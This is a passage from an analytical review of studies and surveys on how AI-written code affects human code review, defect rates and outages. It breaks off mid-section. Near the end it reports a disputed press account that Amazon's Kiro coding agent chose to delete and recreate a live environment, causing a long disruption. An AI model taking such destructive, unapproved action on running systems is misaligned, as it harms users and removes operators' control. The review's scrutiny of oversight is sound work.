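### Time spent checking AI output

The best-known trial of AI coding tools also measured how long developers spent checking the tools' output. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet,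 so the slowdown reflects tools that are now outdated.

Becker and colleagues measured effort directly, which is rare, by labeling screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. Developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so some of that time went into code they then discarded.

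These developers were checking code before a colleague reviewed it, and the trial did not time the colleagues' reviews. Reviewers may have had more to read, since developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. However, developers spent about the same time on changes after review whether or not they could use AI, which suggests that reviewers didn't ask for many more corrections.

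Developers also misjudged the tools' effect. Before the trial they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but they believed it had taken 80. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (about 0.6), so their error was specific to AI. This finding will probably hold up longer than the 19% slowdown, and it is a reason to be cautious when developers report that an AI reviewer saves them time.

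METR's next trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers returning from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speedup is larger.

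Some participants also struggled to report how long a task took, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Any attempt to measure reviewing hours will face the same problem. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work twice as valuable by March 2026, compared with 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

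### Understanding code that AI helped to write

If AI produced code that other people found harder to follow, each review would take more work.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Participants first added a feature to a Java program, some with an AI assistant and some without. Other developers then extended the code without AI. Those who worked on AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the rest in how long they took or in the quality of the code they wrote.

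This is moderately good news for reviewers, but it may not hold for agents, which can produce whole changes that nobody has read. The developers who wrote with AI also appear to have been existing AI users rather than a random half of the group, so their code might have been easy to extend because of their own skills or habits. A reviewer may also have only minutes to learn how a program works, less time than someone extending it would have.

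Reviewers can also get help from the author if the author understands the change. Martin-Lopez, Sánchez and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on productivity and code ownership, which they measured by how well participants could answer technical questions about their own code. RDEL's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes what appears to be the same experiment. Each of 69 participants completed one coding task with AI and one without, then answered the questions without AI or the internet. Median completeness was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without. This makes understanding hard to compare, because participants answered questions about a nearly finished program in one case and a partial one in the other.

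In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with students, those who used ChatGPT considered 45% of their submitted code their own on average, compared with 81% for a group that could use Google but not AI. Only 2 of the 29 ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, against 13 of 26 in the other group. The ChatGPT users also performed better but retained less. If professionals are similar, developers who use AI will be less able to answer reviewers' questions, and reviewers will have to work out more alone. But people can understand code they don't consider their own, and professionals who must maintain their code have more reason to learn it.

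### What reviewers find when an AI has gone first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured how well reviewers detected issues and how long they took. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, and 29 developers produced 72 reviews under three conditions. Reviewers started with no existing review, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this last review and had GPT-4 rephrase it to look AI-generated.

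| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Of these, issues not in the supplied review | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
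| Total time (median) | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |

Professional developers reviewing code without AI found only half of the planted issues, even on small programs. Most of the issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, but some were bugs. In one program, a function for hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of 16, and GPT-4 missed the error.

People who were given GPT-4's reviews found 50% of the issues. If people find half of the issues on their own and GPT-4 independently finds 42%, together they should find 1 − (0.5 × 0.58) = 71%. One possible reason for the gap is that GPT-4 mostly caught issues that people would have caught anyway. Another is anchoring, in which reviewers concentrate on what the tool has flagged and search less elsewhere.

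Tufano and colleagues favor anchoring, and their data on where people commented support it. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those working alone, although individual reviews covered about the same number of lines in both groups. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) also provides some outside evidence against the first explanation. GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10% of the issues human reviewers had raised, while about 40% of its additional comments identified meaningful problems. If people and AI tend to notice different things, a combined review should find more than a person alone.

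But the anchoring to what the tool flagged was only partial. As the table shows, reviewers with a GPT-4 review still added 4.7 issues of their own on average, and those with a complete review added 5.6. The effect on detection is very uncertain. In Tufano and colleagues' statistical model, a GPT-4 review leaves the odds of finding a planted issue almost unchanged, but the standard error is compatible with anything from halving the odds to doubling them.

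Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. Whether an AI review helps or harms probably depends on what it flags.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function used the wrong method to estimate values between known points. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the implementation correct. A person who started from that review would have had a plausible but irrelevant point to check and little reason to examine the method. These tests are too small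 to give a general detection rate.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has finished. This should keep the reviewer's search independent, but it cannot save time, and developers may not want to work that way. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which developers compared AI reviews presented at the start with an assistant that answered questions on request. They generally preferred getting the AI review at the start, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

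### Whether an AI reviewer saves time

Tufano and colleagues found no time saving. AI-assisted reviews took longer on average, although the differences weren't significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even a complete and correct review didn't save reviewers time, because they still read each comment and checked it against the code.

The most favorable result comes from Tata 1mg, an Indian online pharmacy. Khare, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *DeputyDev*, tested an AI reviewer that the company had built and now also sells. For 30 days in mid-2024, in an experiment involving more than 200 engineers, a third of PRs received an AI review and the rest formed two control groups. The final analysis covered 721 PRs:

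| | Control 1 | Control 2 | DeputyDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean review time | 239.6 h | 278.1 h | 198.0 h |
| Median review time | 0.76 h | 0.78 h | 0.41 h |
| Mean review time per line | 12.97 h | 12.29 h | 7.50 h |

The 23.09% reduction per PR is the average of a 17.36% drop against one control group and a 28.82% drop against the other. The reductions per line were 42.19% and 38.98%.

The two control groups received the same treatment, yet their means differ by 16%, so chance alone moved the mean by almost as much as the AI reviewer appeared to when compared with the first control group. The means are around ten days and the medians under an hour, so a few PRs that sat for weeks must dominate the averages. The medians are more convincing, at about 46 and 47 minutes in the control groups and 25 minutes with DeputyDev.

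The reduction in time per line is less impressive than it looks because tiny changes have an outsized influence on it. A one-line fix that waits 20 hours counts as 20 hours per line. PRs of up to 50 lines showed reductions of over 40%, but for those of 201 to 500 lines, time per line was double that of one control group and 8% below that of the other. Khare and colleagues also excluded the largest quarter of PRs from the analysis, so the experiment can't show whether the tool helps with the long changes that reviewers increasingly face.

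All these figures measure elapsed time, including waiting. Khare and colleagues found almost no correlation between a PR's size and its review time (0.004 to 0.095), which would make sense if most of that time is waiting. Reviewers also had AI-reviewed and ordinary PRs in the same queue. If they picked the AI-reviewed ones first, PRs in the control groups waited longer, and that delay accounts for part of the measured saving. Khare and colleagues didn't measure defects. A reviewer might approve sooner because the author has already fixed the obvious problems or because the AI seems to have done the checking, and timestamps can't distinguish between the two.

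Other workplace evidence suggests the opposite. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 PRs, which found that PRs took longer to close on average with automated review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), apparently describing the same study, adds that developers resolved 73.8% of the automated comments. Responding to comments takes time, so the delay may have come from work that improved the code, although developers also complained of faulty and irrelevant comments.

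Meta ran the strongest test of reviewing effort, though of a different tool. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a human reviewer's comment and drafts a fix, which was meant to save the code's author work. In a randomized trial in October and November 2024, Meta showed the drafts, written by GPT-4o, to both authors and reviewers. The time that changes spent in review rose by 5.5%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change rose by 6.7% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 5.5% for this measure too. Reviewers said they felt obliged to check the AI's fix before approving the change, so they had a second piece of code to review.

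Meta then ran a second trial with the drafts collapsed on reviewers' screens. Viewing time was 1.24% higher than without AI, which was not a statistically significant difference. Authors applied the fixes about as often as before, but Meta did not count defects in either trial. Maddila and colleagues conclude that the redesign removed the slowdown. It probably reduced the slowdown, but the 95% range calculated from the reported p-value is roughly −4% to +7%, so a slowdown nearly as large as the one in the first trial could remain.

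*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) similarly found that AI assistance increased participants' workload in an experiment on understanding Java code. The paper attributes this to their having to follow the code and check the AI's explanation at the same time. Experience with Java did not reduce the extra load. The extra load grew little with the size of the code, so it may be proportionally smaller on large changes. Together with the Meta trial and Tufano and colleagues' complete reviews, this is fairly strong evidence that AI help adds to review time as long as reviewers check its output.

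### Longer queues and newer models

None of these experiments varies how many changes are waiting for review, although a longer queue is one of the main ways AI has changed reviewers' work. None compares how many faults people catch in the same code when they believe a person wrote it and when they believe an AI did. The closest evidence on load comes from a study by Fregnan and colleagues, summarized by Tufano and colleagues, that changed only the order of the files within a review. Its 106 participants were more likely to find a bug in the files they inspected first. Attention may fall similarly over a day of reviews, so more PRs could lead to more missed faults even if each PR is no worse, but none of these studies tested this.

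Most participants knew that researchers were recording them and had no review queue of their own to clear, which probably made them more careful than they would be at work. Every program in Tufano and colleagues' experiment also contained at least one planted issue, whereas a reviewer at a company may read many sound changes in a row and stop expecting problems. The 50% detection rate may therefore be higher than reviewers would achieve on similar issues in everyday work. Meta's trials avoid this problem because they took place during normal work.

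The AI reviewers tested date from 2024, so detection rates such as GPT-4's 42% are out of date. How people respond to an AI review may change more slowly. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, reviewers given complete reviews, which simulated a much better tool than those of the time, found far more of the planted issues but saved no time. This suggests that better models will improve detection before they reduce reviewers' workload.

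But the participants had used the tool for only about an hour, which was too short to learn how reliable it was. After months of good results, people may stop checking, as engineers at Anthropic have deliberately done for some files. This would save a lot of time, and protection against faults would then depend mainly on how many the AI detects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that AI review has already largely replaced human review at one mid-sized company.

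## What developers say in surveys

Unlike most of the experiments, surveys reach developers with a real review queue, who can explain why they skim and say whether they understood what they approved. But most of these surveys come from companies with products to sell, and several of the most quoted results depend on how the company grouped the answers.

### Keeping up with reviews at one large company

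The best survey so far is in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Newman, Bird, Butler and Murphy-Hill ran it at a large multinational company, presumably Microsoft, where three of them work and Newman was an intern. They interviewed 24 developers, most with unusually heavy review loads, and then emailed a survey to a random sample of 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. In July and August 2026, 2,590 of them gave usable answers.

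Random sampling makes this survey much more trustworthy than the others in this section, but only 9% of the people contacted responded. Annoyed reviewers may have been more likely to respond, or the busiest may not have had time to. The sample also leaves out anyone who approves changes without ever commenting, so it may miss some of the least careful reviewers.

The median respondent reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, compared with the 2.6 hours logged at Google in 2016. Review loads have probably grown since then, but the two figures come from different companies, and the survey figure is self-reported.

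To measure difficulty, Newman and colleagues asked whether, over the past six weeks, keeping up with the volume and pace of code that respondents were expected or wanted to review had been difficult. Of 911 people who answered, 62% agreed and 18% disagreed. Developers who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived also compared the two periods:

| Compared with before AI-assisted coding | More | Less |
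|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| PRs that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| Authors who could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| PR descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |
| Author responses that did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |

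The first row has 825 respondents and the others about 300 each.

The third row is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that comments per PR rose after firms adopted agents, though the two seem to conflict. A reviewer might leave more comments than before and still feel that a long, unfamiliar change needed another hour of review. Respondents were also judging their reviews against what they would have liked to do, and that standard may have risen if AI-written code needs closer checking.

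The interviews suggest one reason reviews might take longer. Reviewers used to read a change less closely if its author's code usually worked. One interviewee said an author's record no longer helps, because a reviewer can't tell how much of the change the author wrote or thought about, so every PR now needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

Reviewers coped more often by becoming more selective about what they looked at within a PR (57% of 616 respondents) than by setting aside more time for review (34%). In a separate question, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That shift might be a better use of human judgment, or reviewers might be making it because they can't read everything. The interviews contain examples of both.

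### Why AI review didn't go with an easier workload

Newman and colleagues tested whether developers with more exposure to AI review found it easier to keep up. They asked whether and how often respondents had used AI to review, and whether and how often they had seen AI-generated comments on PRs they reviewed. None of these four measures was associated with less difficulty keeping up. Respondents who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

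This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to it. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 reviewers with light loads and 100 with heavy loads, and that AI review lowers the share who struggle by 10 percentage points in each group:

| | Use AI review | Struggle without it | Struggle with it |
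|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 40 of 100 | 30% | 20% |
| Heavy load | 80 of 100 | 80% | 70% |

Of the 120 people who use AI review, 64 (53%) struggle, compared with 34 (43%) of the 80 who don't use it. AI review helps people with heavier and lighter loads, but its users look worse off overall because most of them started with heavier loads.

The survey also had few non-users to compare with users. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review and 93% had seen a review bot comment on a PR. If nearly everyone has some help from AI, comparing people with more and less exposure can't show much about what would happen without it.

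Most respondents still struggled to keep up, even though adoption of AI reviewers was already very high. This suggests that buying an AI reviewer is not enough to solve the problem.

Respondents nevertheless liked the tools. In the survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had reduced it, while 68% said AI had made their reviews faster and 11% said slower. Reviewers could get through each PR faster and still fall behind if PRs also arrive faster. These survey figures are impressions, and 46% of respondents also worried, at least half the time, that they hadn't looked at a PR closely enough after relying on AI.

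### Authors who have not read their own code

Interviewees complained that authors submit code they haven't read. One said that authors, when asked about a change, reply that the AI did it and they left it like that. Another described coaching an author's AI through review comments while the author just passed messages along, and called this "zero responsibility on the authors."

The survey supports part of this complaint. Respondents who said that authors were unable to explain a change more often than before outnumbered those who said less often by nearly two to one, but fewer than a quarter had this problem at least half the time. Respondents also reported no significant change in how often they found problems the author should have caught, and said that authors left comments unaddressed less often than before. Newman and colleagues suggest that the interviewees' accounts may have been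 worse because they had heavy review loads. The survey is therefore the better guide to the typical reviewer's experience, while the interviews describe the experience of the people who do most of the reviewing.

PR descriptions improved while authors got worse at explaining their changes, probably because AI now writes many of the descriptions. A clear description is now much weaker evidence that the author understood the change than it used to be.

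### What reviewers think would help

Respondents picked the two most helpful strategies for coping with code review. These are some of the results:

| Strategy | Used it or saw it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own PR before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
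| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

In a separate question about AI tools, the top strategy was for authors to run an AI review before asking for a human one, and 69% of respondents had used or seen this strategy.

The ranking favors common strategies, because people are unlikely to pick something they have never tried. Training comes last in this table, but only 12% of respondents had tried or seen it. If everyone who picked it came from that group, about four in five of the group put it in their top two. The same calculation gives about two in three for self-review. Training may deserve more attention than its rank suggests, but only a few dozen people picked it, which is too few to be sure.

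Respondents also answered as reviewers, who would naturally like a rule that gives authors more to do. Self-review saves time overall only if authors find problems faster than reviewers would. This is plausible when the author knows the code, but less so when an agent wrote it and the author is also reading it for the first time. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents finding a strategy helpful doesn't show that it works.

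### LeadDev's two surveys

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering leaders, surveyed 377 engineers and leaders in the United States and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points.

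The headline refers to the 47% who said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. However, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents work in places that do both (47 + 82 − 100). CodeRabbit sells a separate review tool, so it benefits from concern about agents that check their own work.

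The answers about understanding are more worrying. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% may include many who were fairly confident, so this number alone doesn't mean much. But 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Telemetry would record all of these people as human reviewers, so this is probably the survey's most useful result for measuring oversight, despite the sponsor.

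On speed, 38% of respondents said review cycles had slowed since their organizations adopted AI, and 25% said they had sped up. An earlier LeadDev survey, reported in April in *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), found a more even split, with 29% saying reviews took longer "with AI," 24% reporting time savings and 47% seeing no change. The article doesn't give the sample size or name a sponsor, and "with AI" could mean reviewing AI-written code or using an AI reviewer. The difference between the two surveys may reflect a real slowdown during 2026, but it could easily come from their different questions and respondents.

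LeadDev also reported earlier in the year that 57% of organizations require a human to review all AI-generated code. Reviewers can meet this requirement without understanding the code they approve.

### Trusting AI code and checking it

Sonar sells software that checks code automatically. In October 2025 it surveyed 1,149 people who had used AI at work, most of them software engineers. According to its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it.

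Both numbers come from five-point scales on which Sonar counted only the answer "completely agree." Because 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct," the remaining 96% includes people who somewhat agreed. For "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it," 48% completely agreed and another 27% somewhat agreed. Someone who mostly trusts the code and usually checks it would therefore count as distrustful in the first figure and careless in the second. Some developers do distrust AI code without always checking it, but the gap between distrust and checking is much smaller than the two headlines suggest.

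The question about checking also concerns respondents' own code before anyone else sees it, so it doesn't measure code review. The answers fit the complaint that developers submit code they haven't read, though some respondents may commit code first and check it before opening a pull request.

In Sonar's survey, 38% of respondents said reviewing AI-generated code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less.

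Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of committed code, up from 42% in the previous survey, and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough. Sonar's summary doesn't give the wording of the question behind the 76%. Given how Sonar presented the 96% figure, the new one is hard to rely on without that wording.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, 14,304 of the 30,903 responses covered trust in the output of AI tools and agents. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output." Another 16% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The question did not cover whether developers actually verify the output. Those who chose the most common answer may trust a small change to familiar code but not a long PR from an agent, which is harder to verify.

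Stack Overflow reported that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026, after combining every 2026 answer that involved some trust. Most of that jump probably comes from a change in the answer options. The 2025 result measured trust in the accuracy of AI output, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* gives it as 33%. A developer who trusts only what is easy to check could have answered no in 2025 but would count as trusting in 2026.

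Stack Overflow's survey has a large sample but may not be representative. The company recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, 2026), and anyone can take part. It also has a commercial interest in how much people trust AI tools, because it sells a product that supplies those tools with companies' internal knowledge.

### Where developers' own accounts fail

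In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents said AI sped up their reviews. They could be mistaken, as developers in METR's trial were when they believed AI had made them faster, so logged times deserve more weight on that question. No log could measure fatigue better than developers' own reports, and in the same survey 56% said review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed.

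Comparisons with the time before AI also depend on memories that may be more than a year old. Few people like to admit that they approve code without reading it, so Sonar's 48% may overstate how many developers always check their code.

Surveys are weakest on escaped defects, because reviewers can't report faults they didn't notice. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 27% said that, at least half the time, they encountered code that looked correct but had a hard-to-spot error. That figure includes only errors that somebody eventually caught. DORA's survey results on delivery stability also depend on what respondents know about failures at their companies, and many companies don't track those failures. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, only 22% said their organizations track escaped defects, compared with 30% that track AI token use.

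## Defects found after code is merged

The number of escaped defects depends on three quantities:

escaped defects = changes × defects per change × share of defects that review misses

A team with invented numbers shows how they interact:

| | Changes a month | Defects per change | Share missed | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 0.2 | 50% | 100 |
| Three times the volume | 3,000 | 0.2 | 50% | 300 |
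| Three times the volume, worse drafts | 3,000 | 0.3 | 50% | 450 |
| Three times the volume, better review | 3,000 | 0.2 | 17% | about 100 |

In the second row, reviewers still miss one defect in two, and each change still carries 0.1 escaped defects on average, but users face three times as many in total. To bring the total back to 100, reviewers would have to miss only one defect in six.

The quantities also affect each other, since extra volume lengthens the review queue, which may make reviewers hurry and miss more defects. The growth in volume is well documented, with about a third more pull requests at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, but the other two quantities are much less certain.

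### Defects in each change

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), the most quoted comparison, analyzed 470 open-source pull requests. The 320 that developers wrote with AI averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the other 150.

CodeRabbit counts as an "issue" anything that fits its own taxonomy, from a security hole to inconsistent spacing, and its own AI reviewer presumably did the counting. The widest gap, more than threefold, was in readability. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and critical and major findings were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common, so minor issues don't explain the whole gap. LeadDev calls these issues defects, and ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* describes them as mistakes, but they are comments a tool made on proposed changes. Such comments can be wrong, and a reviewer may catch a real fault before the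 merge.

The true gap in issues per PR may be larger than CodeRabbit measured. CodeRabbit assumed that people alone wrote any PR without signs of AI, so its human group probably contains some AI-written code. Its reviewer may also miss a larger share of the bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code, as OpenAI's reviewer did in a test with known bugs. But the ratio doesn't account for PR size. In LinearB's data, AI-assisted PRs were 2.6 times as long as unassisted ones. If the same were true of CodeRabbit's PRs, AI-written code would have had about a third fewer issues per line (1.68 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.65). Issues per PR is still the right figure for estimating how many defects escape review, but it's poor evidence that AI writes worse code. The models are also at least a year old.

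In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 open-source projects with at least 100 stars. They ran automatic code checkers on the changed files before and after each commit, and attributed to the commit any new warning on a line it had changed.

Of the 484,366 issues found, 89.3% were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue. About 0.5% introduced a correctness issue, which can make the program fail, and 1.7% introduced a security issue.

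The 0.5% is far too low to be a defect rate, because a checker can't test whether a program does what it is supposed to do. It can detect an undefined variable, for example, but not a discount applied to the wrong customers. False alarms also inflate the figure somewhat. Two of the researchers inspected a sample of 99 issues and found that about 14% were false alarms.

Liu and colleagues also didn't compare the AI commits with human-written ones, so their results don't show that AI writes worse code than people do. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

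Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was 22.8% for issues more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers were steadily removing issues, a smaller share of the older ones would remain. The similar shares suggest that an issue either disappears early or stays for a long time. However, the age groups contain different commits, and the share ranged from 19% to 28% for issues between those ages.

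An issue can also disappear because someone deletes the file containing it. Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, so some of the missing issues may never have reached the main branch. The survival rate for issues in merged code could therefore be higher.

One of their examples is a clear case of a defect missed before merge. Devin added a call to a popular web-scraping tool that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The error stayed in the code for 42 days, although a standard code checker flags this kind of mistake. Teams can prevent such defects by running a checker, which adds no human review time.

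### How much review misses

No study has measured the share of defects that reviewers miss in AI-written code at a company. The nearest figure comes from an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which professional developers missed half of the planted issues in small programs.

The share could rise for two reasons. Pete Hodgson, head of technology at the consultancy Tribe AI, told LeadDev that with AI-written code "the bugs are harder to find, because everything looks so thorough and professional." Reviewers have long used sloppy code as a sign that the author was careless, and AI removes that sign. He, Miller and colleagues also found a lasting rise in complexity after projects adopted Cursor, which would make faults harder to see. But neither reason is direct evidence that the share is rising, and AI reviewers may be catching some of what people now miss.

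### Delivery stability in DORA's surveys

DORA's annual surveys ask respondents about results, such as how often deployments fail. According to a summary on andygauge's personal website, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% drop in delivery stability and a 1.5% drop in throughput. The stability estimate is based on respondents' answers, so it doesn't mean that 7.2% more deployments failed.

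In the 2025 edition (Google, 2025), the association between AI adoption and throughput had turned positive, but the association with stability had not improved. People who had adopted AI more heavily still reported less stable delivery than similar people in similar workplaces. DORA measured adoption by how much respondents relied on AI, how much they trusted it and how often they turned to it. Respondents reported both their AI adoption and their delivery stability in the same survey, so this is weak evidence that AI caused the difference in stability.

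Larger deployments could explain why heavier adopters had more failures even though they also reported better code. If each change has a 1% chance of causing a failure, a deployment of five changes fails 4.9% of the time and a deployment of seven fails 6.8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁷), though no single change has become riskier. DORA's data can't confirm this explanation, but this example shows why a failure rate per deployment is a poor substitute for an escape rate per change.

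Google checked whether instability hurts product performance and worsens burnout less when teams adopt AI, and found no evidence that it does, although some engineers argue that instability matters less when AI helps teams fix problems quickly.

There seems to be no newer survey estimate. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), which DORA still listed as its latest report in July, is a guide to calculating financial returns. It tells companies to expect temporary instability after they adopt AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) reports that the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% in the guide's model. This increase is probably an assumption in the guide's sample calculator, whose inputs DORA tells companies to adapt, rather than a new measurement.

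7ynk3r also cites DORA for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request. Faros reports the same figure, so a reader who sees it attributed to both could mistake one data set for two that agree.

### Outages at Amazon

Amazon is the best-known case of outages that the press has linked to AI-assisted work, and the company disputes much of the coverage.

In March 2026, four severe incidents hit Amazon's retail website in one week, as Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relates from the *Financial Times*. One of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon responded to the coverage with a public statement. The two accounts differ on most points:

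| | Press reports | Amazon's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter, and the line was gone before the meeting it was for | Only one incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Cause | An executive wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established | In the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki |
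| New rules | "Controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store | No new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools |

Both accounts of AI's role could be true. If an engineer asks an AI tool what to do and then makes the change by hand, the change is AI-assisted but the code isn't AI-written. Amazon denied only that the code was AI-written. According to Fortune (2026), the company said at the time that "a software code deployment" had caused an outage that month. An escaped defect may well have caused that outage, whoever wrote the code, but Amazon hasn't said whether anyone reviewed the change or what a reviewer could have noticed.

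The accounts of the new rules may also be compatible. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews before deploying it. If the rule covers all changes to those systems, it isn't aimed specifically at engineers who use AI, and Amazon's denial would be accurate. A second review would also give engineers on those systems much more code to read, whatever share of it AI wrote.

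In an earlier incident, in December 2025, Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro chose to delete and recreate a live environment, causing a 13-hour disruption in part of China, according to a *Financial Times* account repeated in Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*. A senior employee told the *Financial Times* that there had been two such outages and that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", The Stack reports.

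Amazon confirms one event, which affected a single cost-tracking service in one region. It blames a person who misconfigured access permissions, says it received no customer inquiries and calls the claim of a second outage "entirely false". It also confirms that it now requires peer review for production access. On either account, the damage came from an action on a running system, and there was no pull request to review.

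So neither episode is a confirmed case of a reviewer approving faulty AI-written code. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed did describe outages from AI-generated commits, but the company is anonymous.

AI can also contribute to outages without writing any of the code. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that some of the failures in November 2026 came from patches that IT teams had rushed out to fix security flaws that AI had found. AI increased the number of urgent changes, and the rush may have increased the share of faults that got through.

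*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey comes from Undo, which sells debugging software, and covered large companies with complex, critical systems.

The 81% figure is weak evidence that AI made incidents more frequent. Suppose a company has ten incidents in six months, AI contributed to 20% of its changes, and those changes fail as often as the rest. The chance that at least one incident involves AI is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The leaders' estimate that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it is more informative, though it's unclear how they would know this.

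### Why the figures disagree

He, Agarwal and colleagues found a flat revert rate at the one mid-sized software company they studied, and Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports, while Faros reports 242.7% more incidents per PR. All three are counting what somebody recorded:

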